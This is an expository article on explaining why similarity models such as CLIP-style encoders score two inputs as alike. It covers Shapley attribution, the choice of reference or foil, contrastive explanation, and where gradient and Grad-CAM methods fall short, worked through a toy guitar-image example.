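# Explaining why a model finds two inputs similar, relative to a reference

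## Similarity scores, attributions and references

A similarity model is a machine-learning model that takes two inputs and returns a number for how alike they are, or how well one suits the other. Search engines use such models to match queries with documents or pictures, and recommendation services use them to match listeners with songs. The number comes without a reason. Explaining it means tracing it back to parts of the inputs, such as words in a text or regions of a picture. People who want an explanation very often have a comparison in mind, such as why one picture ranked above another that looked just as good. The answer can be quite different from the reason the picture matched at all.

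A high similarity score alone also doesn't show how two texts are alike. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* that it may reflect shared meaning, a looser relatedness, relevance to a question, or just many words in common.

### From two inputs to one score

Most similarity models work in two steps. A neural network, the encoder, first turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents the input. A short formula then compares the two embeddings.

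Inside the encoder, a text starts as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and a picture as a grid of regions. Each piece gets its own vector, and the layers of the network refine these vectors, usually mixing information between pieces. The encoder must finally combine the vectors into one, and a common way to do this, as Opitz and colleagues describe, is to average them. An average is a sum of small contributions, so we can separate them by piece. But because of the mixing, the last-layer vector at a word's position also carries information from its neighbours, so its contribution isn't that word's alone.

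When both inputs are of the same kind, one encoder normally serves for both, an arrangement known as a Siamese network. Pictures and text are harder to bring together. CLIP, a 2021 model from OpenAI, has one encoder for images and another for text, and *Generative Models* (2026) describes how training ties the two together: it raises the similarity of matched image-text pairs and lowers that of unmatched ones, until a photograph of a cat and the phrase "a photo of a cat" get nearby embeddings. More recent models tend to use a single network for everything. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel as the Common Language*, trace this shift from separate encoders to one shared vision-language model, and *Autoregressive Retriever* (2026) gives a typical case, where the same encoder handles queries and items, and either may be text, an image or both. (Some models keep several vectors per input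 instead of one. The system that Yuan and colleagues built finds the best partner for each query vector among the candidate's vectors and adds up those best matches.)

The comparison formula is usually one of two. Write $e_x$ and $e_y$ for the embeddings of inputs $x$ and $y$. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, which leaves only the angle $\theta$ between them:

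$$e_x \cdot e_y = \|e_x\|\,\|e_y\|\cos\theta, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{e_x \cdot e_y}{\|e_x\|\,\|e_y\|}.$$

*Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (2026) gives an example with vectors chosen by hand. "Cancer therapy" is (1, 0), "tumor treatment" is (0.8, 0.6) and "weather forecast" is (0, 1). The cosine between "cancer therapy" and "tumor treatment" is 0.8, and between "cancer therapy" and "weather forecast" it is 0. Multiplying the vector for "tumor treatment" by five raises its dot product with "cancer therapy" from 0.8 to 4, but the cosine stays at 0.8 because the direction has not changed.

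So the two formulas can rank the same results differently. Feng and Watanabe (2026), in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, note that the choice between them is largely a matter of convention. CLIP uses cosine, while DPR, a well-known text-search model, uses the dot product. They also prove that, for a fixed query, the length of the query's embedding multiplies every score by the same amount and so cannot change the order of the results, whereas the length of a result's embedding can. Under the dot product, then, a result may rank first because its embedding points in a similar direction to the query's or because its embedding is long.

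Researchers disagree about whether cosine similarity is meaningful. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck et al., 2024) showed that training can determine the dot products of embeddings but leave their cosines arbitrary. For example, doubling one entry in every query vector and halving the same entry in every result vector changes the cosines but not the dot products. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) attributes this to training with one formula and measuring with another, and argues that the problem disappears if the embeddings have length one from the start, under a suitable training objective. Both points seem right, and both suggest that anyone explaining a score should explain the formula the model was trained with.

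Whatever the formula, a search engine returns the candidate with the highest score, so only differences between scores affect the ranking. A feature that adds two points to every candidate's score doesn't change which candidate comes first.

### Dividing a score among parts

An attribution divides a model's score, or a difference between scores, among parts of the input. Of the many methods for doing this, the Shapley value has the strongest theoretical basis. It comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how groups of players share what they earn together. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

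The ingredients are a set $N$ of players and a value function $v$, a rule that gives a number to every subset $S$ of the players: what that subset would earn on its own. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

The bracket on the right is what $i$ adds when it joins the group $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders of arrival in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So the formula gives the average of what $i$ adds on arrival, over all orders of the players.

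Suppose Ann alone earns 10, Ben alone earns 20, and the two together earn 50. Ann adds 10 if she comes first and 50 − 20 = 30 if she comes second, so her Shapley value is the average, 20. Ben adds 20 or 40, so his is 30. Together they earn 20 more than they would separately, and the formula splits that surplus equally.

Why this average and not some other? The usual answer is that it is the only rule with four properties, which Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues (2021), in *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning*, carried over to similarity models:

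- Symmetry: credit does not depend on how the players are labelled, so two players who always add the same amount get the same credit.
- Dummy: a player who never changes the value of any group gets zero.
- Linearity: if one value function is the sum of two others, each player's credit is the sum of the credits under those two, and scaling the function scales the credits.
- Efficiency: the credits add up to exactly $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the value of the full group minus the value of the empty one.

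Sources group these axioms differently. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* lists three, because its version of efficiency already covers players who add nothing. A more serious concern is that the uniqueness proof might depend on how the rule treats every possible game, when a person explaining a score cares about only one. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) mostly resolves this by showing that it is enough to impose the axioms on that game, its subgames (the same game with fewer players), and any game built from these by adding and subtracting.

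For a model, the players are parts of the input, and $v(S)$ is the model's score when the parts in $S$ stay and a masking value replaces the rest. The masking value could be black pixels, an average colour or material from another picture. Hamilton and colleagues also allow a distribution of masking values, with $v(S)$ as the expected score.

By the efficiency axiom, the credits add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, where $v(\emptyset)$ is the score of an input in which filler has replaced everything. A Shapley attribution therefore always explains the difference between the score of the actual input and the score of a reference, which can be a blank input, another example or a set of examples. People who fill the gaps with black pixels have also chosen a reference, perhaps without realizing it. The four axioms don't help with this choice, because they determine how to divide the payoff only after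 $v$ has been chosen.

### Why this rather than that

Philosophers have made a similar point about causes. Lipton's *Making a Difference* starts with two explanations of a famine in India. A peasant there attributes it to the drought, and an official of the World Health Organization attributes it to the government's failure to stock food reserves. Neither is wrong. The drought explains why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, and the missing reserves explain why there is one in India rather than in other countries. The event is the same, but in each case the questioner contrasts it with a different alternative, called the foil.

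Under Lipton's difference condition, an explanation of why P happened rather than Q should cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q failed to happen. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, reports that people do select among many causes this way, by looking at where the fact (P) and the foil (Q) differ.

For example, a program labels a photograph "crow", and a user asks why it is a crow rather than a magpie. The beak, the wings and the black head are all evidence for a crow, but a magpie has them too. The belly answers the question, because it is black here and would be white on a magpie. If the user had asked why the bird is a crow rather than a seagull, the black head would have been a good answer.

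Lipton rejected a rival to his condition for a reason that also applies to search. David Lewis had proposed that an explanation of P rather than Q should cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q occurred. Lewis went to Monash University rather than to Oxford in 1979 because Monash invited him, and that invitation would not have caused a trip to Oxford. If Oxford had invited him too, Lipton says, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test but would no longer explain the choice. Similarly, a picture of a guitar player might beat a picture of a guitar in a search. The guitar in the first picture raised that picture's score and did nothing for the second picture's. It would count as a reason the first picture won by Lewis's test, but not by Lipton's, because the second picture also has a guitar.

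Lipton's account fits search results in two other ways. First, a foil can be compatible with the fact. One can ask why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, a late effect of syphilis, even though both men could have had it. Similarly, a winner and a runner-up can both be good matches. Second, choosing a foil holds fixed everything the two cases share, including things the questioner does not know about. This is useful for embeddings, because nobody has a full list of what their numbers encode.

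The condition gives no way to weigh several differences at once. Lipton admits that there is usually more than one, and that some may count against others. *Rethinking Explanations*, a 2026 paper that translates his condition into description logics (formal languages for stating what is known about a domain), likewise finds that the difference condition alone may fail to explain the contrast. It adds requirements about what the two cases have in common. Attribution can help with the weighing because it gives each part a positive or negative number, but it cannot settle what counts as a counterpart. Two photographs, for example, come with no rule for matching regions of one to regions of the other.

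### The running example

Hamilton and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on real images in 2021. Their query and the best result both showed guitar players, and the second-best result showed a guitar. The explanation highlighted the guitar when they used no reference image, and the player when they used the second-best result as the reference.

In a toy example, each image has two regions, and the encoder describes each region by two numbers, or channels, which measure how much guitar and how much person it contains. The embedding of an image is the average over its two regions, and the score $s$ is the dot product of two embeddings. The query $x$ and the result $y$ both have a guitar in the first region and a person in the second. The foil $b$ has the same guitar in the first region, but its second region is empty.

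| Image | Region 1 (guitar, person) | Region 2 (guitar, person) | Embedding | Score with $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query $x$ | (4, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 1) | |
| Result $y$ | (4, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 1) | 5 |
| Foil $b$ | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | 4 |

The result $y$ has a score of $s(x,y) = 2 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 5$, and the foil $b$ has a score of $s(x,b) = 2 \times 2 + 1 \times 0 = 4$, so $y$ scores higher by 1. Cosine similarity would give the same order, with 1 for $y$ and about 0.89 for $b$, but the dot product is easier to decompose.

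Under Lipton's condition, only the region of $y$ with the person can explain the lead of 1, because $y$ and $b$ are identical in the region with the guitar. Both regions add to the score of 5, the guitar more than the person, but how much credit each one gets depends on what replaces it when it is removed.

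## Why attribution methods built for one input fall short

Researchers developed most attribution methods for classifiers, which take one input and return a score for each possible label. The simplest method, gradient times input, multiplies each number in the input by the rate at which the score changes with that number (the gradient). People often use the same methods to explain a similarity score between two inputs. This can go wrong in five ways, some of which have little to do with the second input.

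### Credit belongs to pairs

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, start from the simplest possible encoder, one that multiplies the input by a fixed matrix $W$. Column $w_i$ of that matrix is what one unit of feature $i$ adds to the embedding, so $e_x = \sum_i x_i w_i$ and $e_y = \sum_j y_j w_j$. Multiplying out the dot product gives

$$s(x,y) = e_x \cdot e_y = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, x_i\, y_j .$$

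Every term on the right contains one feature of $x$ and one feature of $y$, so no term belongs to a feature of $x$ alone. A pair adds a lot to the score when both features are present and the encoder represents them in similar ways.

The encoder in the guitar example is linear too, because averaging is. Each pair of regions contributes a quarter of the dot product of the two regions, since each average brings in a factor of one half. The score of 5 then splits like this:

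| | Guitar region of $y$ | Person region of $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Guitar region of $x$ | 4 | 0 |
| Person region of $x$ | 0 | 1 |

In $y$, raising the guitar number of either region by 1 raises the score by 1, and raising the person number by 1 raises it by 0.5. Gradient times input therefore gives 4 to the guitar region (4, 0) and 1 to the person region (0, 2), which adds up to 5. The same calculation for $x$ also gives 4 and 1. Presented together as one explanation, the two heat maps assign 10 points of credit for a score of 5, because they count the credit for each pair of regions once in $x$ and again in $y$. Deleting regions one at a time also counts the credit twice, because removing the guitar from either picture lowers the score by 4.

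Halving every credit removes this double counting and gives 2 and 0.5 in each picture. These are also the Shapley values if all four regions are players and the masking value is zero. But the halved credits no longer show which region in one picture was paired with which region in the other.

Real encoders aren't linear, so their similarity scores can depend on single features as well as pairs, depending on the reference point. Eberle and colleagues use a Taylor expansion of the score around a reference point, which gives a constant, terms for single features of $x$ or $y$, terms for pairs, and higher-order terms. They remove the constant and the single-feature terms by putting the reference point almost at zero and considering only encoders for which scaling the input scales the embedding by the same factor.

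### The wrong reference

Gradient times input uses an implicit reference. With a linear encoder and a dot product, its credits for $y$ add up to the difference between $s(x,y)$ and the score of an input made of zeros. If $y$ is a search result that scores 5, the credits explain why it scores 5 rather than 0, but someone comparing it with a result that scores 4 wants to know what accounts for the one-point difference.

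Zero is at least a neutral choice under the dot product, because an embedding of zeros scores 0 with everything. The difficulty is finding an input that has this embedding, since a black picture or an empty sentence usually doesn't. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, ran into this when they extended a single-input method to pairs of words. Write $r_x$ and $r_y$ for the references and $A_{ij}$ for the credit of a pair. Their credits satisfy

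$$\sum_{i,j} A_{ij} = s(x,y) - s(x,r_y) - s(r_x,y) + s(r_x,r_y),$$

so they add up to the score only if the last three terms cancel or vanish. To make them vanish, Möller and colleagues took a string of padding tokens (filler without content) as the reference and subtracted its embedding from every other embedding. This shift changes the scores, so they had to retrain the model.

They also had to stop using cosine as the score they explained. A vector of zeros has no direction, so its cosine with anything is undefined. Using a vector close to zero doesn't help, because its cosine still depends on its direction, however short it is. In the guitar example, an embedding with a tiny amount of guitar and nothing else has a cosine of 0.89 with the query, while one with a tiny amount of person has a cosine of 0.45.

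Möller and colleagues describe the loss in performance from their changes as modest. On a standard benchmark of sentence similarity, their best adjusted model reached a correlation of 85.9 (out of 100) with human ratings, against 87.6 for the ordinary version. Both figures use cosine, but the exact attributions explain the dot product, on which the adjusted model reached 82.6. A user who wants to explain the same score they use therefore loses 5 points rather than 1.7. A 2024 follow-up avoids retraining, but its attributions are approximate.

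Gradient times input does even worse under cosine. The credits for $y$ add up to the rate at which the score changes as $y$ is scaled up. Cosine ignores length, so this rate is zero if the encoder's output scales with its input. In the guitar example, every region of $y$ and $b$ gets zero credit, although the cosines are 1 and 0.89.

A well-defined reference can still be the wrong one for a comparison. Relative to zero, the guitar region of $y$ gets 4 and the person region gets 1, so a heat map would show the guitar as four times as important. But the foil has the same guitar, so with $b$ as the reference, the guitar gets 0 and the person gets 1, as Lipton's difference condition requires. Switching to pairs without changing the reference would not fix this, because the table above also gives 4 of the 5 points to the two guitars.

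Even the right foil must be aligned with the result. If the guitar in $b$ were in the second region instead of the first, its score would still be 4, but comparing the pictures region by region would give +4 to the guitar region of $y$ and −3 to the person region. These credits still add up to the lead of 1, but they don't explain it.

### Two heat maps side by side

Another shortcut is to explain a classifier's predictions instead of the similarity score. It makes a heat map for the prediction on each picture and checks whether the two maps highlight the same things. If both highlight a guitar, the guitar seems to be why the pictures are similar.

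The decomposition into pairs shows why this doesn't follow. What a feature of $x$ contributes depends on the features of $y$ and on how similarly the encoder represents them, and a map made from $x$ alone contains neither. Suppose a classifier's guitar score is simply the first number of the embedding. Its heat maps for $x$, $y$ and $b$ all assign full credit to the guitar region, so they agree perfectly, but the two similarity scores differ because of the person. Two inputs can also be similar without their maps agreeing. If we swap the two regions of $y$, its heat map no longer overlaps with that of $x$, but the similarity remains 5 because the average ignores position.

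In 2020, Eberle and colleagues used BiLRP, their method for pairs, to explain the similarity of two animal pictures based on the last features of the image classifier VGG-16. They expected a match between the large animals in the two pictures, but most of the credit went to a small white calf at the right of the first picture. Separate maps of the main animals in each picture could have agreed very well without revealing this.

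Comparing attribution maps is a reasonable way to find out whether a classifier uses the same evidence in two pictures, but it doesn't show whether the pictures' embeddings are close, or why.

### Grad-CAM and regions that have no effect

Grad-CAM is a popular way to make heat maps for image networks. It works on the feature map, an intermediate grid with a value for each channel at every location. Let $z_{c,p}$ be the value of channel $c$ at location $p$, and let $f$ be the rest of the network, which turns the grid into a score. Grad-CAM computes the derivative of the score with respect to every $z_{c,p}$, averages each channel's derivatives over all locations, and uses that average as the channel's weight at every location. The heat at a location is the weighted sum of its channel values, usually with negative results set to zero.

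Hamilton and colleagues prove that this averaging can break the dummy axiom, under which a part that never changes the score gets no credit. Their proof compares Grad-CAM with integrated gradients, a 2017 method that follows a straight path from a reference $r$ to the actual input and averages the derivatives along it:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{c,p} = (z_{c,p} - r_{c,p}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(r + \alpha (z-r)\bigr)}{\partial z_{c,p}}\, d\alpha .$$

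These credits add up to $f(z) - f(r)$. If the reference is zero and only the path's endpoint, $\alpha = 1$, is used instead of the whole path, the credit of location $p$ summed over channels becomes $\sum_c z_{c,p}\, \partial f/\partial z_{c,p}$, which is gradient times input. Grad-CAM uses the same formula but replaces the derivative at $p$ with the channel's average derivative over all locations. The two match only if each channel has the same derivative at every location. Otherwise, a location with a derivative of zero can still get credit, because the average includes nonzero derivatives from other locations.

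If the model in the guitar example erases the first region of $y$ before averaging, the score falls to 1, all of it due to the person. The derivatives are (0, 0) in the erased region and (1, 0.5) in the other, so their average is (0.5, 0.25). Grad-CAM therefore gives 2 to the guitar, which has no effect on the score, and 0.5 to the person. Hamilton and colleagues did the same test on a real image model by erasing the left half of the feature map. Grad-CAM still highlighted the left half, while integrated gradients and a Shapley method gave it no attribution.

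The failure also occurs in classifiers. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a variant of VGG-16 in which fixed zero weights cut off the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image. The model's top five guesses still included the right label 87% of the time. On pictures with one object in the visible part and another in the cut-off part, Grad-CAM and most related methods highlighted much of the cut-off area, which couldn't affect the prediction. Taimeskhanov et al. also proved, for a small network with random weights and half its input cut off, that the expected Grad-CAM score is positive wherever the image contains anything, if the network has more than 20 filters.

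Both demonstrations use networks with an artificial blind spot, so they don't show how often Grad-CAM goes wrong on an ordinary search engine. If the model averages the feature map and takes a dot product, the derivatives are the same everywhere and Grad-CAM gives the correct 4 and 1. If it averages and then takes a cosine, the derivatives are also the same everywhere, but the credits add up to zero before Grad-CAM drops the negative ones. Hamilton and colleagues repair the method by applying integrated gradients to the feature map, location by location.

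### Holding one input fixed

Several papers reject single-input methods for similarity models in general. Möller and colleagues called them "not directly applicable" in 2023. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) rules out integrated gradients for models with two encoders, on the grounds that similarities come from interactions between the inputs. Opitz and colleagues likewise conclude that attributing similarity to single features isn't enough, because the two embeddings are multiplied together.

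As a claim about what one can compute, this is too strong. Once the query $x$ is fixed, $s(x,\cdot)$ is a function that takes one input and returns one number, just like a classifier's score for one label. For the query in the guitar example, the score of any picture is twice its guitar number plus its person number. Hamilton and colleagues build their single-part methods on this step. Their value function leaves $x$ whole and masks only the parts of $y$ outside $S$:

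$$v(S) = s\bigl(x, \mathrm{mask}(y,S)\bigr).$$

Any method that can explain a classifier can then explain $v$. The user has to specify the fixed input, the reference and the single number to explain, because an embedding alone has no single score to attribute.

Nothing counts twice in this setup, because the parts of $x$ are not players. The regions of $y$ get 4 and 1 relative to zero, or 0 and 1 relative to the foil. One can equally well fix $y$ and explain the parts of $x$, but that answers a separate question, and adding the two sets of credits brings back the total of 10. The credits for $y$ depend on the query. If the query showed only a person, the guitar in $y$ would get nothing, as it should. So the interaction between the inputs doesn't prevent us from explaining the similarity for one particular query. Even BiLRP runs a single-input method on each input, once for every embedding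 dimension, before it combines the results into pairs.

Heat maps don't show which part of one input matches which part of the other. Hamilton and colleagues mention two photographs of people playing with dogs, arranged differently. A heat map can highlight the people and the dogs without showing that the people match the people. A small change to the guitar example shows the problem exactly. Let the guitar and the person both have strength 2 in $x$ and $y$, so that the score is 2 and each region of $y$ gets a credit of 1. If we swap the regions of $y$, each still gets 1, although the first region of $x$ now matches the second region of $y$. The credits for $x$ don't change either, so even both heat maps together can't distinguish the two cases. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) notes that one can recover credit for single features from credit for pairs, but this example shows that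 the reverse is impossible.

In *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025), Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues tested attribution methods on CLIP. They joined four pictures into one, wrote captions naming one to four of the objects, and measured the share of credit that linked each word to the correct picture. Random credit would score 0.25. Grad-ECLIP, a gradient method that credits parts individually, scored 0.68 with one object in the caption but only 0.28 with four. Shapley values for individual parts fell from 0.70 to 0.37. XCLIP, which credits only pairs of a word and an image region, rose from 0.73 to 0.92.

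Such a test is bound to favour pairs, since a single heat map can't connect the word "dog" to one picture and "car" to another. The test doesn't show that single-part credit is wrong for questions that need no matching. XCLIP also did poorly when Baniecki and colleagues deleted parts of the inputs and checked whether the score changed as the credits predicted. They suspect this is because XCLIP leaves out the effects of single parts and of pairs within one input.

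There are also far more pairs than individual parts. One version of CLIP divides a picture into 196 patches, so a picture with a 30-token caption has 226 parts but 25,425 pairs. A user can find which regions put one picture ahead of another without computing pairs, by fixing the query and using the runner-up as the reference. To find what in the query those regions matched, the user has to compute at least the pairs that link the two inputs, which number 5,880 in this example.

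## Choosing the reference and the difference to be explained

Before we divide credit among the parts of an input, we have to choose the total the credits should add up to. "Relative to a reference" can mean at least three different totals, which are 1, 5 and 0 in the guitar example.

### Three differences

The query $x$ and the result $y$ both show a guitar and a person. The reference for the result, $b$, shows the same guitar alone. Let $a$, a reference for the query, show the person alone. The regions of $a$ are (0, 0) and (0, 2), so its embedding is (0, 1), which gives $s(a,y) = 1$ and $s(a,b) = 0$.

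| | Total to divide | Question | Guitar example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result difference | $s(x,y)-s(x,b)$ | Why $y$ rather than $b$? | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Pair difference | $s(x,y)-s(a,b)$ | Why this pair rather than that pair? | 5 − 0 = 5 |
| Interaction | $s(x,y)-s(a,y)-s(x,b)+s(a,b)$ | What do $x$ and $y$ share beyond either one's match with a reference? | 5 − 1 − 4 + 0 = 0 |

The result difference suits rankings, because the query stays the same and the total is how much higher one result scores than another. The pair difference suits questions about two separate pairs, such as why a music service treats one pair of songs as near-duplicates but not another. Both inputs change, so parts of both $x$ and $y$ can receive credit.

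The interaction here is 0 even though the two pictures are identical. For a dot product, the interaction equals $(e_x - e_a)\cdot(e_y - e_b)$, so it compares only what each picture has beyond its own reference. The query has a guitar that $a$ lacks, (2, 0), and the result has a person that $b$ lacks, (0, 1). These differences share no feature, so their product is 0. If we use the guitar picture $b$ as the reference for both inputs, both differences are the person, (0, 1), and the interaction is 5 − 4 − 4 + 4 = 1.

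The pair difference contains the interaction:

$$s(x,y)-s(a,b) = \underbrace{s(x,b)-s(a,b)}_{\text{change the query}} + \underbrace{s(a,y)-s(a,b)}_{\text{change the result}} + \text{interaction}.$$

If $a$ is the person picture, this is $5 = 4 + 1 + 0$. If the guitar picture is on both sides, it is $1 = 0 + 0 + 1$. Adding a person to only one of two guitar pictures leaves their score at 4, but adding a person to both raises it to 5.

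For an encoder that averages, followed by a dot product, the credits that Hamilton and colleagues derive for pairs of parts add up to the interaction, and so do the credits of Möller and colleagues from the previous section. With $a$ and $b$ as in the table, those credits would add up to 0, although $y$ leads $b$ by 1. To explain the lead with pairs, the user needs an $a$ that scores zero with every input (a later section covers how to get one). The terms with $a$ then vanish, and the interaction equals the result difference.

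Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) distinguishes two kinds of comparison. The first compares what happened with a foil, something that did not happen. The second compares two things that both happened, in different situations. "Why did $y$ come first rather than $b$?" has a foil, because $b$ didn't come first. "Why does this pair score 5 and that pair 0?" compares two actual events. These kinds correspond only loosely to the result and pair differences, since $s(x,b) = 4$ is also a score the model actually gave.

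### The foil and the masking value

A reference can serve as a foil, which is the alternative in the question, or as a masking value, which replaces the parts of the input that the method removes. One can easily name a foil in the question and then leave it out of the calculation.

Suppose we want to explain the lead of $y$ over $b$, so we subtract the foil's score from the value function but keep filling gaps with blanks:

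$$v(S) = s\bigl(x, \mathrm{mask}(y,S)\bigr) - s(x,b).$$

The Shapley formula uses only differences between values of $v$, so the constant $s(x,b)$ cancels. The guitar region of $y$ gets 4 and the person region gets 1, the same as without $b$. The credits add up to 5 rather than to the lead of 1, because $v(\emptyset)$ is now −4.

One solution is to use the foil to fill the gaps as well, replacing each removed region of $y$ with the corresponding region of $b$. When every region is replaced, the input is $b$, so $v(\emptyset) = s(x,b)$ (without the extra subtraction) and the credits add up to the lead. The guitar gets 0 and the person gets 1. Hamilton and colleagues did this in their guitar search, but replaced locations in the encoder's feature map instead of pixels.

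The jobs can also stay separate. We can blank out the same regions in $y$ and in $b$ and take the difference between the two scores each time:

$$v(S) = s\bigl(x, \mathrm{mask}(y,S)\bigr) - s\bigl(x, \mathrm{mask}(b,S)\bigr).$$

Here $b$ is the foil and the blank is the masking value. The credits are again 0 and 1, but only because the toy encoder is linear. A real encoder may represent a picture with a blank patch differently from one with a patch of another picture, so the two approaches can give different credits. Both also assume that corresponding regions of $y$ and $b$ show corresponding things, a problem that the section on Shapley credit for single parts discusses.

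### Blank inputs

A blank input is the easiest reference to use because it requires no knowledge of the other candidates. It is also the same for every result, so a user can compare the credits of different results. It is suited to explaining why a result scores well at all. A blurred copy of the input keeps the rough colours and layout, so the credit goes to the detail that blurring removes. A mean input represents what is typical in the data.

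A blank reference is not always neutral. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, discuss pressure recordings of the esophagus, in which low values can mean that normal muscle contractions are missing. Integrated gradients multiplies each credit by the difference between the input and the reference, so a reference of zeros gives little or no credit to the low values that show the disease.

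The usual defaults also give different results. In *From Abstract to Actionable*, Xu, Chau and Burden (2025) explained a model's predicted price for a 1,360-square-foot house in King County, Washington. The house's size lowered the price by about $97,000 when they filled in missing features with values from the training data regardless of the house's other features, and by about $316,000 when they chose values that fitted those features. Readers can't tell from either result what size of house this one is being compared with.

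### The runner-up or a comparable case

In a search, the runner-up is the obvious foil for the top result $y$. It is a real item that the user can look at, and anything it shares with $y$ gets no credit if the two are aligned. But the explanation then depends on what else is in the collection. If someone uploads a near-copy of $y$, the copy becomes the new runner-up and all the credits shrink towards zero, although neither $x$ nor $y$ has changed.

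Xu and colleagues propose a reference that depends less on luck. Their model is the estate agent who prices a house by starting from a similar house that sold recently and adjusting for the differences. Their method, Pairwise Shapley, picks one real case $x'$ from the data and fills every gap in $x$ with the values from $x'$. They consider three ways of picking it:

- at random, as a baseline;
- by a general measure of similarity, such as cosine or Euclidean distance;
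- by criteria from the field, which for houses include location, size, condition and date of sale.

A feature with the same value in both cases gets no credit. If the cases differ in only one feature, that feature gets credit for the whole difference. Swapping the cases reverses the sign of every credit, so if floor space adds $20,000 when we compare house A with house B, it subtracts $20,000 when we compare B with A. If the reference varies from input to input according to some rule, we generally can't make this kind of check.

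But the criteria we choose partly determine the answer. If we pick a comparison house on the same street, we exclude location from the explanation, even if it is the main reason both houses are expensive. That is right for a buyer who has already settled on the street, but misleading otherwise. In the guitar example, picking "another picture with a guitar" as the comparable case rules out the guitar as the explanation.

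### Counterfactuals as references

A rejected loan applicant usually wants to know how they differ from similar applicants the bank accepted. Albini, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, argue that the usual references make a different comparison. SHAP, a popular family of Shapley methods, replaces the features it leaves out with values from a background set of examples, often the whole training set. It then compares an applicant who has a new account and no mortgage with average customers, many of whom own homes and have had accounts for years. Limiting the background set to accepted applicants helps, but many of them may still be very different from the rejected applicant.

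Their alternative, Counterfactual SHAP, uses a separate background set for each input, made up of counterfactuals, which are nearby inputs on which the model decides differently. In their experiments, these were the 100 nearest training examples with the opposite decision. The method also reports whether the input's value for each feature is above or below the set's average, because a Shapley value alone doesn't show in which direction to change the feature.

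To test this, Albini and colleagues simulated people who change the features ranked most important by an explanation until the model's decision flips. A better explanation lets them flip it with less change. On two credit datasets and one wine-quality dataset, Counterfactual SHAP did better than each of three fixed background sets more often than it did worse. The choice of reference may not fully account for this result, because the simulated people using Counterfactual SHAP also got directions specific to their own case. Those using the other methods got one general direction per feature, based on its correlation with the outcome in the training data.

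A similarity score is not itself a decision that can flip, so applying this idea to similarity requires choosing one, such as whether $y$ ranks first or appears on the first page of results. The counterfactuals for $y$ would then be pictures much like $y$ that don't meet that criterion.

Counting how often each feature changes in the counterfactuals is simpler than computing Shapley values, and *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows when the two methods give the same answer. They differ in the paper's example, where six features all equal 1 and the model outputs yes if feature 1 is present together with either feature 2 or both 3 and 4. A counterfactual sets the first five features to 0, which changes the output to no. Counting gives each of the five a share of 1/5, but their Shapley values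 for the yes-or-no decision are 7/12, 3/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 0. The Shapley values differ because feature 1 is necessary for a yes, features 2 to 4 matter only in some combinations, and the model never uses feature 5.

The two methods agree if restoring any one or more of the features changed by the counterfactual brings back the yes. They must also explain the decision instead of the underlying score, and each counterfactual's count must be divided by its number of changes. Three counterfactuals in the example qualify. One removes only feature 1, which gets all the credit. The other two remove feature 2 together with either 3 or 4, and each removed feature gets 1/2. For the same input and model, feature 2 therefore gets half the credit relative to two of the counterfactuals and none relative to the third.

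The choice of counterfactuals also affects how explanations rank features in practice. Albini and colleagues removed superfluous changes from the counterfactuals on three datasets about credit and income. The correlation between the feature rankings before and after was 0.43 to 0.84 for the Shapley methods and 0.03 to 0.77 for counting.

### Averages over many references

A background set raises the question of how the answers for its members combine. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show that they simply average. Let $f$ be the model, and let $z(x,r,S)$ be the input that takes the parts in $S$ from $x$ and the rest from a reference $r$. Comparing $x$ with this one reference gives the game

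$$v_{x,r}(S) = f\bigl(z(x,r,S)\bigr) - f(r).$$

For a distribution $D$ of references, $v_{x,D}(S)$ is the average of $v_{x,r}(S)$ over $D$. Because Shapley values are linear, the credits are averages as well:

$$\phi_i(v_{x,D}) = \mathbb{E}_{r\sim D}\bigl[\phi_i(v_{x,r})\bigr].$$

The same holds for similarity if we fix the query and let $f$ be the score of a result. So an explanation relative to a thousand reference pictures is the average of a thousand explanations, each relative to one picture.

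Averaging over references can hide effects with opposite signs. Suppose the guitar search also finds a picture $c$ with the same guitar and a more prominent person, (0, 4), in the second region. Its embedding is (2, 2) and its score is 6, so it ranks above $y$. The person region of $y$ gets +1 relative to $b$ and −1 relative to $c$. If $b$ and $c$ together form the background set, the person and the guitar both get 0. Only the person affects the ranking, but a user would conclude that it has no effect.

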